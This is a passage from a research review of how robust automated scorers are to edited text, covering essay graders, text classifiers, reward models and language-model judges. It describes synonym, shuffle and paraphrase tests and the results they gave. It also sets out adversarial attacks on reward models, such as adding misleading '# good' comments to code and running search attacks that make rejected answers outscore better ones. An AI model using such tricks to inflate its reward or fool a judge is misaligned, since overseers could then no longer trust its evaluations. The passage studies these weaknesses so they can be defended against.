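Singla and colleagues looked for the cause of such failures by estimating how much each word contributes to a grade. They tested SkipFlow, a memory network and a scorer based on BERT, with average kappas between 0.74 and 0.78 on ASAP. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from an empty essay b and moves in small steps towards the real essay x. At each step, it measures how strongly the score F depends on word i, and it adds up the results:

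contribution of word i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the empty essay) to 1 (the real one). The contributions of all the words add up to the essay's score.

In an essay about library censorship, SkipFlow's score came entirely from roughly the first 30% of the text. Most of the BERT scorer's grade came from markers that separate parts of the input and have no meaning. Singla and colleagues then deleted words from essays, starting with the words that contributed least. The BERT scorer kept 95% of its original kappa with one word in four deleted, and the other two scorers did so with even more words deleted.

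They conclude that these scorers behave like "bag-of-words" models, which depend on the words a text contains and not on their order. This would explain why shuffling sentences often has little effect on the grade. It would also mean that most synonym substitutions have no effect, while the few that replace an influential word could change the grade a lot. The same scorer could then look overstable on one essay and oversensitive on another.

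The deletion test probably makes the scorers look worse than random deletion would, because it removes the words whose loss matters least. When Singla and colleagues deleted 40% of the words this way, the memory network's scores barely moved, but they fell by 20% in an earlier study that deleted a similar number.

In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) raise the more basic objection that integrated gradients assigns credit to one word at a time and ignores how words interact. Coherence depends on these interactions, so the method could miss a scorer's use of coherence.

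To test oversensitivity, Singla and colleagues searched for "trigger" words. Adding a few of them changed the score of about 95% of essays. Many of these words were common in training essays that had a particular grade. They also trained programs to detect essays that exploit either weakness, with over 90% accuracy in most cases.

### Three expectations about replaced words

Unlike Kabra and colleagues, Tashu and Horváth (2022), in *Synonym-Based Essay Generation and Augmentation for Robust Automatic Essay Scoring*, expect an essay's grade to stay roughly the same when a program replaces its words. They used BERT to replace the most important words in each essay with similar ones, and treated changes in the output of three neural scorers as a lack of robustness. Retraining the scorers on the original and edited essays together made them more robust to the edits and improved their overall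 performance. Philip and Tashu (2024), in *Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring*, extended this training from words to phrases.

The reasonable expectation depends on how good the substitutes are. When Chiang and Lee checked BERT's suggestions on news items, fewer than one in a hundred were synonyms in the right sense. If the substitutes in the essays were similarly poor, the training may have taught the scorers to overlook badly chosen words. Better performance on ordinary essays doesn't rule this out, because it could come from the extra training text alone.

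Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite essays with richer vocabulary and more complex sentences. They expect these changes to raise the grade because the rubrics of the major English tests reward both. In one essay by a student who wanted to open a shop, "store" became "boutique" and then "emporium". Many teachers would find the result pompous, but a grader who followed the rubric literally might give it more marks.

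Each of the three expectations is right for some word replacements. Automatic replacement usually produces a mixture of these, so its average effect on the grade is little help in judging whether the scorer is working properly.

### Sentence order in newer scorers

Wang and colleagues compared two types of scorer on essays by learners of English. The first were BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, trained on human-graded essays. The second were the large language models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, which graded essays by following instructions, sometimes with a few examples. Wang and colleagues shuffled sentences either within each paragraph or across the whole essay.

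One of their collections has only three grades: low, medium and high. A shuffle could make a BERT-type scorer much less confident without changing the grade it gives. They therefore converted its probabilities into a score from 1 to 5:

score = 1 × P(low) + 3 × P(medium) + 5 × P(high)

Suppose an essay's chance of "high" falls from 90% to 60%, and its chance of "medium" rises from 10% to 40%. The grade is still "high", but the score falls from 4.8 to 4.2. A test that counted only changed grades would miss this drop.

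The BERT-type scorers responded to errors and to the complexity of the language, but did poorly on logical structure and coherence. The large language models also responded to organisation, and their written feedback reflected the edits. Without further training, however, their scores agreed less with human grades, so choosing a scorer by this agreement (kappa) alone would have favoured the BERT-type scorers, which were worse at judging organisation. With a few graded examples or some extra training, the language models could do well on both agreement and organisation.

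Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested a 2021 version of DeBERTa. They trained it on 15,528 school essays graded from 1 to 6 and tested it on another 10,356, where it reached a kappa of 0.87. Scrambling the words of an essay lowered its score by 2.10 points on average, while scrambling larger stretches of text lowered it by only 0.06.

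The paper suggests that the model may be largely insensitive to the order of ideas. Its shuffling test doesn't fully show this, because the essays were cut at line breaks and not at the ends of sentences. In most essays the resulting pieces would be paragraphs, so shuffling them leaves most sentences next to their original neighbours. An essay with no line breaks would not change at all. The result is good evidence that paragraph order had little effect on this scorer, but it doesn't show how a true sentence shuffle would affect the scores.

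The large drop for scrambled words shows that the scorer does more than count words, at least within sentences. The drop depended heavily on the original grade. Essays that human graders had given a 6 lost 4.29 points, while those given a 1 lost only 0.39 because they had almost no room to fall. The average drop would therefore be larger in a sample with more good essays.

Ravindran and Choi also added ten words typical of high-scoring essays to the end of each essay, which slightly lowered the average score. This is compatible with Singla and colleagues' result, because they found their trigger words by searching for words that would change the score. The old trick of repetition still worked. Writing the whole essay out twice raised its score by 0.93 points.

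### Language models that grade short answers

In 2026, *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* tested Qwen 2.5, an open-weight language model with 72 billion parameters, on school science answers. The model received the question, a reference answer and a rubric. Of all the edits in the study, synonym substitution reduced the model's agreement with human graders the most, but this doesn't show that the model relied on particular words.

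The study kept the human grades given to the original answers, so when a bad synonym made a correct answer wrong and the model rejected it, the study counted that as an error. The paper looks closely at only two such cases, too few to show how common they were. But paraphrasing, which can change even more of the wording, had almost no effect or a slightly positive one. This suggests that bad synonyms caused much of the drop.

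The model's grades also varied without any edits. When it graded each answer ten times in another part of the study, all ten runs agreed on 54% of the answers with five possible labels and 85.6% with two. A tester who graded each version once could mistake this variation for an effect of the synonyms. Grading the original several times would show how much variation to expect.

Walsh and Ivan provide a cleaner test of wording because their exam, which covers teamwork and similar skills, isn't meant to measure writing style. However, they rewrote whole answers rather than just replacing words. Their scorer uses GPT-5-series models to check answers for particular behaviours, such as suggesting a way to settle a disagreement. A statistical formula turns these findings into a score from 1 to 5.

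They had a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, rewrite each of 545 answers at six reading levels while keeping its meaning. The table gives the average results. The reading level is the American school grade the text would suit. Cohen's d is the change in the average score divided by the typical spread of scores, and by convention 0.2 is small.

| Reading level | Words per answer | Average score | Cohen's d (95% interval) |
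|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 42.3 | 2.89 | −0.19 (−0.27 to −0.10) |
| 4.7 | 47.1 | 3.00 | −0.09 (−0.17 to 0.00) |
| 6.5 | 48.9 | 3.05 | −0.05 (−0.14 to 0.03) |
| 7.6 | 48.2 | 3.10 | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.08) |
| 8.6 | 47.7 | 3.08 | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.06) |
| 10.5 (original) | 54.0 | 3.11 | – |
| 13.2 | 48.9 | 3.22 | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.19) |

These effects are small but consistent in direction. The most complex versions scored 0.33 points higher on average than the simplest ones. Some of this difference may be justified, because the simplest versions were about a fifth shorter than the originals and may have lost some content. But the most complex versions were also shorter than the originals and still scored higher than them, so length doesn't explain that result. The scorer may give slightly higher scores to sophisticated language, or the rewriting may have made some points clearer.

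These averages could also hide rises and falls that cancel out, which separate counts like those of Kabra and colleagues would reveal.

Walsh and Ivan also checked that the scorer was not simply giving every answer much the same score. When they matched answers with questions about a different skill, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69. Repeating an answer lowered its score slightly (d = −0.24), whereas repetition had raised scores in Ravindran and Choi's test. Walsh and Ivan both work for the company that runs the exam. They tested only one scoring system, so other systems based on language models may behave differently.

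### Old and new models

Across these studies, scorers trained on human-graded essays tend to agree well with human graders but respond weakly to changes in the order of sentences or paragraphs. Yannakoudakis and Briscoe found this in a scorer with hand-chosen features, Farag and colleagues in an LSTM, and Wang and colleagues in BERT and its successors. Ravindran and Choi's result is consistent with this. The scorers probably respond weakly because students almost never hand in shuffled essays, so a scorer can learn to predict most grades from vocabulary, errors and length without learning much about order.

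Large language models that grade by following instructions seem to do better, but the direct evidence comes mainly from Wang and colleagues, who tested no models newer than 2024. None of these studies has run a true sentence shuffle on a scorer built on GPT-5 or a newer model. Current models may well handle this test easily, since they have improved so much at other tasks, but a scorer's response also depends on its rubric and instructions.

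The gap is wider for synonyms. None of the studies has had people grade essays with carefully checked substitutions, without seeing the originals, and compared those grades with a scorer's. Without that comparison, a changed grade could mean either that the scorer has a weakness or that the substitutions made the writing worse.

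## What have they found in classifiers, reward models and language-model judges?

Classifiers often change their label when a search algorithm replaces a few words with supposed synonyms, yet keep it when all the words are shuffled into random order. Both results can come from relying on a few telling words. Researchers have tested reward models and language-model judges mostly with paraphrases, which change some verdicts, though it is often unclear whether those verdicts should have stayed the same.

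### Synonym attacks on classifiers

The early synonym attacks targeted models that label reviews as positive or negative, or sort news by topic. GeneticAttack appeared in 2018 and PWWS in 2019, followed by TextFooler. In a comparison in *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024), TextFooler changed a BERT classifier's label for 65.2% of AG News items and 72.4% of short film reviews.

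The checks by Morris and colleagues and by Chiang and Lee suggest that bad substitutes explain much of that success. But Xu and colleagues also noticed that the attacks needed to change very little text. TextFooler replaced only one word in 17.0% of its successful edits to news items and 49.2% of those to film reviews. The same word often worked in many texts. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made the classifier label business news as technology news.

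They measure this weakness by giving each word w in the classifier's vocabulary a flip capability:

flip(w) = (correctly classified sentences that w can flip) / (all correctly classified sentences)

A word can flip a sentence if the label changes when the word replaces any one of the existing words. The classifier's robustness ρ is 1 minus the average flip capability over the whole vocabulary V:

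ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) Σ flip(w)

In their experiments, 95% of words could each flip the label of at least 6.5% of the sentences. Some of these flips may be correct, because the measure doesn't require a sentence to keep its meaning. "The film is not good" becomes praise if "very" replaces "not", and a neutral word can rightly change the label if it replaces the only word that expressed an opinion. The "online" example is better evidence of a fault, because a business story that mentions the internet is usually still a business story.

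Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025), in *Precision vs. Perturbation*, ran synonym attacks in Ukrainian, where a program has to give each substitute the right grammatical ending. They tested three classifiers on news headlines, customer reviews rated one to five stars, and Telegram posts that might contain manipulative language. In the simplest attack, they tried dictionary synonyms for common words one at a time and kept the most harmful one. This lowered accuracy by 2.7% to 12.6%. A version of TextFooler that could replace several words lowered it by up to 40.3 percentage points.

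In a manual review of 900 edited texts, only 23–40% of the single-word replacements were acceptable, compared with 38–51% for TextFooler and 36–42% for BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from a masked language model. One edit turned Formula 1 "teams" into "commands", because the same Ukrainian word can mean both. Another turned "very nice cookie! fresh, aromatic" into praise for milk. Milk isn't a synonym for cookie, but the swap doesn't change what star rating the review should get, so the share of bad replacements doesn't show how many of the changed labels were justified.

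Mudryi and Ignatenko then gave GPT-4o texts that had fooled the smaller classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 44% on the original reviews to 29% on the versions edited by TextFooler. On headlines edited by the same attack, it fell by less than a point, but the paper's abstract gives a range of 6.9 to 15.0 points, which leaves this result out. The sample doesn't represent ordinary Ukrainian well because the researchers chose texts whose labels had been easy to change. That may also be why GPT-4o did so badly on the original reviews.

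### Why shuffling often leaves the label alone

*ShufText* shuffles the words of a text, which is a harsher edit than shuffling its sentences. It first selected texts that a classifier had labelled correctly, then counted how many kept their label after the shuffle. The film reviews it used have two possible labels, and the questions have six, such as person, place or number.

| Model | Film reviews, same label | Questions, same label |
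|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 93.3% | 85.8% |
| LSTM | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| ULMFiT | 83.4% | 71.2% |
| BERT | 83.0% | 66.5% |

ULMFiT and BERT, which were pretrained on large amounts of general text, changed their labels more often. They were also the most accurate on the original texts.

The paper treats a high figure as a sign that a model relies too much on keywords. But it is hard to say what else the classifier should have done with "Hawaii state a When did become", which is still recognizable as a question about a date, because it had no label for nonsense. The paper concedes this and objects mainly to the models' confidence. In most cases, the median probability of the chosen label stayed above 0.85.

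A second experiment in the paper added "shuffled" as an extra label and trained the models on examples of it. BERT then recognised 98.0% of the shuffled reviews and 94.6% of the shuffled questions, with almost no loss of accuracy on the originals. The LSTM recognised only 33.1% and 28.4%. BERT could therefore learn to use word order, but the original tasks had seldom required it.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, also found that the results depended on the task. They tested BERT and two related models on six tasks with two possible answers each, again using only examples that the models had got right. When they shuffled the words of one sentence, the models kept between 75.7% and 89.4% of their correct answers on five of the tasks, including judging sentiment and deciding whether two questions have the same meaning.

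Guessing would keep 50%, so these figures make the models look less sensitive to order than they were. Pham and colleagues correct for this with a sensitivity score, where p is the percentage of correct answers kept:

s = (100 − p) / (100 − 50)

A score of 0 means that shuffling had no effect, and 1 means that accuracy fell to chance. Sentiment classification scored 0.32. The sixth task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, scored 0.99. On that task, the models correctly called most of the shuffled sentences ungrammatical, but the study graded their answers against the original labels.

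Pham and colleagues also swapped two nouns in each sentence, turning "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" This tests understanding better than a full shuffle because the swap usually changes the meaning but keeps the sentence grammatical. Models that compared questions still kept 86.9% of their answers. Sentiment models kept 97.8%, which is less worrying because swapping two nouns rarely turns praise into criticism.

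A simple bag-of-words model shows how a classifier can fail a synonym test and pass a shuffle test. It gives each word v a weight and adds up the weights of the words in the text:

score(r) = b + Σ weight(v) × count(v, r)

Here b is a constant, and a positive total means a positive review. For example, the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is thrilling" has a total of 0.8 if b = 0 and the weights are −1.2 for "thin", +2.0 for "thrilling" and 0 for the other words, so it is labelled positive. If "electrifying" was rare in the training reviews and has a weight of only 0.1, replacing "thrilling" with it lowers the total to −1.1. The label becomes negative although the opinion is the same. Shuffling cannot change the total because every word is still there.

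The same model also gives "It was good, not bad" and "It was bad, not good" identical scores, so its perfect result on a shuffle test is not evidence that it understands the text.

The experiment with the extra label shows that BERT is more than a bag-of-words model, but on easy tasks it can behave rather like one. Pham and colleagues found that a single important word was enough to predict a review's sentiment at least 60% of the time. Extra training to make a model more sensitive to word order improved its results on most of their tasks, but not on sentiment.

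### Reward models

*reWordBench* applied 28 kinds of edits to pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Each pair has a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and the reward model should score the better one higher.

Nine of the edits follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks, adding a random web address or writing the prompt in a simple cipher. Ten imitate noise that might occur in practice, such as paraphrasing the text, translating it into Spanish and back, converting it to speech and back, adding typing errors or deleting one word. The other nine apply to particular subjects. Four alter computer code, one alters the format of mathematical answers, and four add "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to make a model ignore its safety rules.

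None of the 28 uses WordNet or shuffles sentences. Paraphrasing and back-translation come closest to synonym substitution. A paraphrase can also reorder words, as when "Dolphin and shark" becomes "Shark and dolphin".

Most of the edits apply equally to both answers, and the test asks only whether the better one still wins:

f(better) > f(worse) should imply f(better′) > f(worse′)

This avoids a problem with most of the essay tests. Extra quotation marks might justify a lower score because they make an answer uglier, but they make both answers uglier by about the same amount, so the ranking should stay the same even if the scores change.

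The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the ten models tested. Before the edits, they ranked about nine in ten pairs correctly.

| Edit | Skywork-Reward, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork-Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One word deleted | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Typing errors (nearby keys) | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Paraphrase | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| Back-translation | 15 | 14 | 13 |
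| Look-alike characters | 32 | 35 | 32 |
| Swapped format of maths answers | 23 | −1 | 15 |
| Misleading comments in code | 71 | 40 | 57 |

The last two rows show the clearest failures. In RewardBench, the right mathematical answer always appears in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats leaves the mathematics unchanged, but it lowered the score of the smallest model in the table by 23 points. The code edit added "# bad" after each line of the better program and "# good" after each line of the worse one. These comments don't affect how the programs run, but the same model then picked the better program only 22% of the time, far below chance.

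The losses after paraphrasing are harder to interpret because Llama-3-70B-instruct rewrote each answer separately, so it could have improved a clumsy answer more than a good one. If the better answer had won partly because of its style, a rewrite could remove that advantage, and the preference should weaken. The paper reports only some small manual checks of whether the rewrites kept the meaning. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that a paraphrase can accidentally change the qualities that make an answer good.

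Among the seven models that output a score directly, 18 of the 28 edits also changed which one was most accurate. A developer choosing a reward model by its RewardBench result could therefore easily pick one that does worse than another model on slightly different text.

### Training on paraphrases

*reWordBench* also tries a remedy, which is to train a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. If s is the human score for answer r, and r̃ is a paraphrase of r, training minimises the average of

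(f(r) − s)² + α (f(r) − f(r̃))²

The first term keeps the model close to the human scores. The second penalises any difference between the model's scores for the two versions, and α, which the study set at 10, controls the weight of that penalty.

The best-known result comes from Chat Hard, a part of RewardBench where the answers differ subtly. The edits lowered accuracy by an average of 16.6 points after ordinary training and 8.7 points after training with the paraphrase penalty. But about half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the edited pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%.

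The loss from paraphrases fell from 5.0 points to 1.4 on ordinary chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on safety questions, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 on Chat Hard. This may be because paraphrasing removes some of the subtle differences that Chat Hard depends on, in which case no training could restore the original ranking.

Tamber and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about paraphrase training. They tested reward models and two kinds of search model: retrievers, which find passages for a query, and rerankers, which order those passages. Their attacks edit a rejected answer or an irrelevant passage until it scores higher than the right one. The program tries 256 versions at each step, keeps the most successful and edits those again, for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 versions of one text.

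The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against reward models, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps. The last column gives the share of cases in which adding an unrelated sentence to a good answer raised its score.

| Training | Simple letter and word edits | Swaps guided by the model's gradients | Swaps from a masked language model | Unrelated sentence |
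|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| With paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Paraphrase training barely reduced the attacks' success rates, although the attacks needed between a quarter and a third more steps. It gave rerankers no protection, and most attacks on them succeeded slightly sooner than before.

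These results are compatible with those in *reWordBench*, because its edits don't target any particular model, while Tamber and colleagues search for the worst case. Training on paraphrases teaches a model to treat different fluent versions of an answer alike, but a search isn't limited to fluent English and can continue until it finds a string of words that the model overrates. The studies also used different training data and base models, which may explain some of the difference.

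The success rates probably overstate the danger too. An attack counts as successful whenever the edited answer outscores the better one, even if the edits improved it. For instance, a masked language model could replace a wrong date with the right one.

Tamber and colleagues' combined training leaves paraphrases out. It uses simple edits, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and small changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. For most of the text edits, it adds a penalty only when the edited version r′ scores higher than the original:

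max(0, f(r′) − f(r))²

The paraphrase penalty favors equal scores, which is right if the edit is harmless. This one allows the score to fall, which suits edits that usually damage the text. But it doesn't require a fall, so a model that gave both versions the same score would incur no penalty.

Combined training made reward models much harder to fool with the first two kinds of attack and almost eliminated the effect of unrelated sentences. Swaps from a masked language model, the attack most like synonym substitution, still succeeded 97% of the time. The reward models were also more useful for training. Tamber and colleagues used them to train a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash compared its answers with those of a version trained on an ordinary reward model. At one setting, the version trained on the new reward models won 46.1% of comparisons and lost 39.9%,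 with the rest tied.

Srivastava and colleagues train a reward model on both harmless and harmful changes. A language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one respect, such as accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach it what to ignore, they pair two answers with a question that neither addresses and label them a tie. In one comparison, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%. On a re-creation of reWordBench with 23 edits, their model beat both comparison models on 21. Versions trained without any ties did worse, which suggests that a reward model needs examples of both harmless and harmful changes.

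### Language-model judges

*Judge Reliability Harness*, from the RAND Corporation, describes software that tests a judge for both invariance and sensitivity. The invariance tests use harmless edits, including paraphrases, extra blank lines and changes in length. In the "label flip" test, a language model rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric but keeps the same topic and structure.

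The study tested four judges on student essays graded from 1 to 6, on two sets of answers to dangerous requests, and on records of AI agents at work. On FORTRESS, a set of requests related to national security, the judges gave the expected verdict for an average of 83% of unedited copies, 57.5% of paraphrases and 50% of flipped answers. By these averages, they were both oversensitive and overstable.

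But each test used only about ten texts. If a judge gets six out of ten right, its true rate could be from 26% to 88%, at 95% confidence. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, and it may have toned down some of the dangerous answers, which would justify a different verdict. However, the human reviewers accepted all of these edits without changes.

For essays, the table shows each judge's average distance from the expected grade, in points, so lower is better. For agent records, it shows the percentage of correct verdicts on 16 records that the researchers edited to break the rules and 16 that they edited to follow them.

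| Judge | Unedited essays | Paraphrased essays | Records edited to break rules | Records edited to follow rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.60 | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.10 | 0.80 | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 for records) | 0.90 | 1.20 | 68.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 1.20 | 87.5% | 75.0% |

Paraphrasing clearly increased the error only for Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama came closer to the expected grades on paraphrased essays than on unedited ones, so the new wording doesn't explain their errors. Under this test, a judge is wrong whenever its grade differs from the expected one, even if it would have given the original essay the same grade.

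The expected grade is also doubtful for a paraphrased essay, because GPT-4o mini probably improved the students' English. Judges did worse on essays than on the safety questions, and the paper suggests this is because essays have more possible grades. Improved English could also be part of the reason.

The agent records are better evidence because the people checking them made far more corrections, including to 14 of the 16 records edited to break the rules. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of these violations, while Gemini wrongly flagged four of the records edited to follow the rules as violations. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, because both judges got 26 of the 32 records right.

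The harness doesn't test sentence shuffling. Its layout edits add blank lines and spaces but leave the sentences in order. The closest evidence comes from older judges and is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and similar models responded to shuffled sentences in learners' essays. *Judge Reliability Harness* cites a 2024 test called FBI, in which judges often missed deliberate damage to an answer's facts, reasoning or coherence.

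### Changing the order of what a judge compares

Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether the two sentences in each of 1,725 pairs meant the same thing, and tested the effect of swapping their order. If sentence A means the same as sentence B, then B means the same as A, so nobody needs to check that the swap preserves the right answer.

The swap had little effect on the models' F1 scores, which combine the share of "same meaning" verdicts that were right with the share of true matches that the model found. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.74 to 0.72, and GPT-4o mini's stayed at 0.67. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.77 to 0.76, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 0.65 to 0.66.

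Like an average score, an unchanged F1 can hide changes that cancel out, and the paper doesn't report how many verdicts changed.

Order mattered more in a task closer to ordinary judging, in which the models had to predict which of two long answers to a question a person would prefer, or say that neither was better. Swapping the answers lowered F1 from 0.53 to 0.50 for GPT-4o and from 0.56 to 0.51 for the smaller model. Guan and colleagues suggest that longer inputs make models more sensitive to order, though the tasks also differ in difficulty.

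These swaps change the order of the answers but not the text within them. They can reveal a preference for whichever answer comes first, but not whether a judge detects that the sentences within an answer are out of order. *JudgeSense* rewords the judge's instructions and leaves the scored text unchanged, so it doesn't test how the judge responds to changes in the text either. To test that, a tester should therefore keep the instructions and the order of the answers fixed and edit only the text.

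## What does a changed or unchanged score prove?

An unchanged score proves little on its own, because a scorer that ignores meaning can pass both tests perfectly. A changed score may mean that the scorer relies on surface form, but a bad synonym or chance could just as easily be the cause.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

A bag-of-words model passes every shuffle test because its score doesn't depend on word order. One with random weights would do as well on these tests as one trained on a million essays.

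A scorer that only counts words, like the length-only scorer Rangel and Davalos built, passes both tests if each replacement is a single word.

Shuffling also preserves other surface features. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) reports strong correlations between human scores and the number of sentences, which shuffling doesn't change. The paper also counts transition phrases. A scorer that rewarded words like "therefore" might seem to assess organisation, but its score would stay the same even if shuffling put every "therefore" after the wrong sentence.

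The number of different words in an essay is a partial exception. In *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (2025), it was the feature most correlated with essay scores. Shuffling can't change it, but synonym substitution can. If an essay uses "big" three times and a program changes one to "large", the count goes up by one, unless the essay already contained "large".

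A pass is therefore evidence of understanding only if a scorer without any understanding would probably have failed.

Chen and colleagues put this formally. They describe a judge by two numbers:

S = the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not change it

R = the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should change it

Neither S nor R limits the other. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, but averaging S and R gives each of them 0.5, so a tester should report the two numbers separately.

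A high S can be misleading, as their experiment on scientific claims shows. Llama 4 Scout tied for the highest S among the judges, keeping its verdict after 97.9% of the harmless edits, but it had the lowest R, changing its verdict after only 9.3% of the edits that should have changed it. Someone who ran only the invariance test would have preferred it to Claude Haiku 4.5, which had an S of 91.7% but an R of 56.1%.

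R can be compared fairly between judges only if their S is similar. These judges gave graded scores, and the researchers chose the cut-off that turned each score into a verdict. If the cut-off is in the middle of a judge's usual scores, edits of any kind change its verdict more often, which raises R and lowers S. Chen and colleagues therefore required every judge to have an S of at least 0.90 before comparing R.

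### Matched sensitivity tests

The solution is to add an edit that changes the meaning but otherwise resembles the harmless one. The table shows how the two simple scorers would respond to four edits of "The dog bit the old man."

| Edited sentence | Same facts? | Word counter | Bag-of-words model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog bit the elderly man." | Yes | No change | Changes if the weights differ |
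| "The dog bit the young man." | No | No change | Changes if the weights differ |
| "The dog did not bite the old man." | No | Changes (two more words) | Changes if the weights differ |
| "The old man bit the dog." | No | No change | No change |

Swapping the roles of the dog and the man is the hardest of these edits for a simple scorer to detect, since both scorers are certain to miss it. Negation is a less reliable test because it usually lengthens the sentence, which can change even a word counter's score. The tester can control for this with "The dog did indeed bite the old man," which has as many words as the negated version but states the same facts as the original.

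Antonym swaps pair naturally with synonym swaps because the program can replace the same word in the same place. *TextFlint* (2021), a toolkit for testing language models, offers both and can also add or remove a negation. Its example of a synonym swap changes "He loves NLP" to "He likes NLP", which is noticeably weaker. It recommends antonym swaps for tasks such as labelling parts of speech, where the swap is an invariance test because the grammar, and therefore the right answer, stays the same.

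Training a model to withstand synonym substitution can make it more vulnerable to antonym substitution. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained the models on texts with randomly substituted synonyms, then attacked them with both synonyms and antonyms. An antonym attack succeeds if the model keeps its answer when it should have changed it.

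After this training, synonym attacks on BERT succeeded 11% of the time, down from 36%, but the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 67%. Accuracy on the original texts hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the damage.

The choice of synonyms may explain part of this. The synonyms used in training came from each word's nearest neighbours in a set of ordinary word embeddings, and these neighbours often include opposites. If some opposites were used as synonyms, the training directly taught the models to ignore the change in meaning.

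Chen, Ji and Evans also trained models on both kinds of edit, to represent synonym versions of a text as similar to the original and antonym versions as different. With the better of two variants of this training, antonym attacks on BERT succeeded 34% of the time and synonym attacks 26%. Both rates were lower than after ordinary training, but training on synonyms alone protected better against synonym attacks.

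### When the criterion changes instead

A sensitivity test can also leave the text alone and reverse the grading criterion. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 1,000 health conversations, each with an answer from a language model and a criterion from a clinician. Another language model reversed each criterion, so an answer that met the original should fail the new one, and vice versa. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases when Gemma had written the answers and in 32.2% when Llama had.

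The details suggest that the judge's main problem was hardly ever finding a criterion met, which is a more specific fault than general insensitivity. For Gemma's answers, it found both the original and the reversed criterion violated in 82.4% of cases. It gave only 184 favourable verdicts out of 2,000, so at most 184 of the 1,000 pairs could have had one verdict of each kind, and 168 did.

Some of those double failures may be correct, because an answer can fail two opposite criteria. If the original criterion is that the answer advises the patient to see a doctor, and the reversed one is that it advises the patient not to, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the criteria had opposite meanings, but that check doesn't rule out such cases.

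They also ran a test that kept the criterion and changed the answer, which is closer to the tests of edited text. For each criterion, a language model wrote one answer to meet it and one to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the judge got both answers right in 37.7% of them and both wrong in 17.8%. The two verdicts differed in all of these cases, so counting every difference as a success would have given a success rate of 55.6%. A sensitivity test should therefore check the direction of a change as well as whether there was one.

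Overall, the judge accepted 59.4% of the answers meant to meet the criterion and 39.6% of those meant to violate it. That is a poor result, but the judge is a small model from 2024, and the model that wrote the answers was also small and may not always have followed its instructions. The paper lists a temperature of 1.0 for all its models, which makes their output fairly random, and doesn't report how often the judge changed its verdict on an identical text.

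### What can make a score change

A score can change after a synonym edit for at least four reasons.

The edit may be invalid, as with many of the wrong-sense synonyms that PWWS inserted. In the study by Chen and colleagues, only 96 of 190 supposedly harmless edits passed a human check. Their program had padded some sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which add a claim about the evidence. In one batch of 46 padded or expanded sentences, most annotators thought the edit had changed how much was claimed for 67.4% of the sentences. After the researchers blocked such phrases, that share fell to 10.9%.

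The scorer may also be random, which the tester can measure by scoring the unedited text twice.

The effect of unusual wording is harder to isolate. A synonym may have the right sense but be so rare that it seldom appeared in the scorer's training data. The tester can compare rare and common synonyms for the same word, and if only the rare ones change the score, rarity is the likely cause. Sensitivity to rare words is still a weakness in a grader of factual content, but it matters less if few writers use them.

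The last possibility, which the test is meant to detect, is that the scorer relies on particular words or their order when it should rely on what the text says. This explanation is convincing only after the tester has accounted for the other three.

### Correcting for invalid edits

An invented example shows how much the first two causes can matter. A classifier labels 1,000 texts twice without any edits, and 4% of the labels change. After synonym edits, 18% of the labels (180 texts) change. Human readers then check all the edits without seeing the labels and find 250 invalid.

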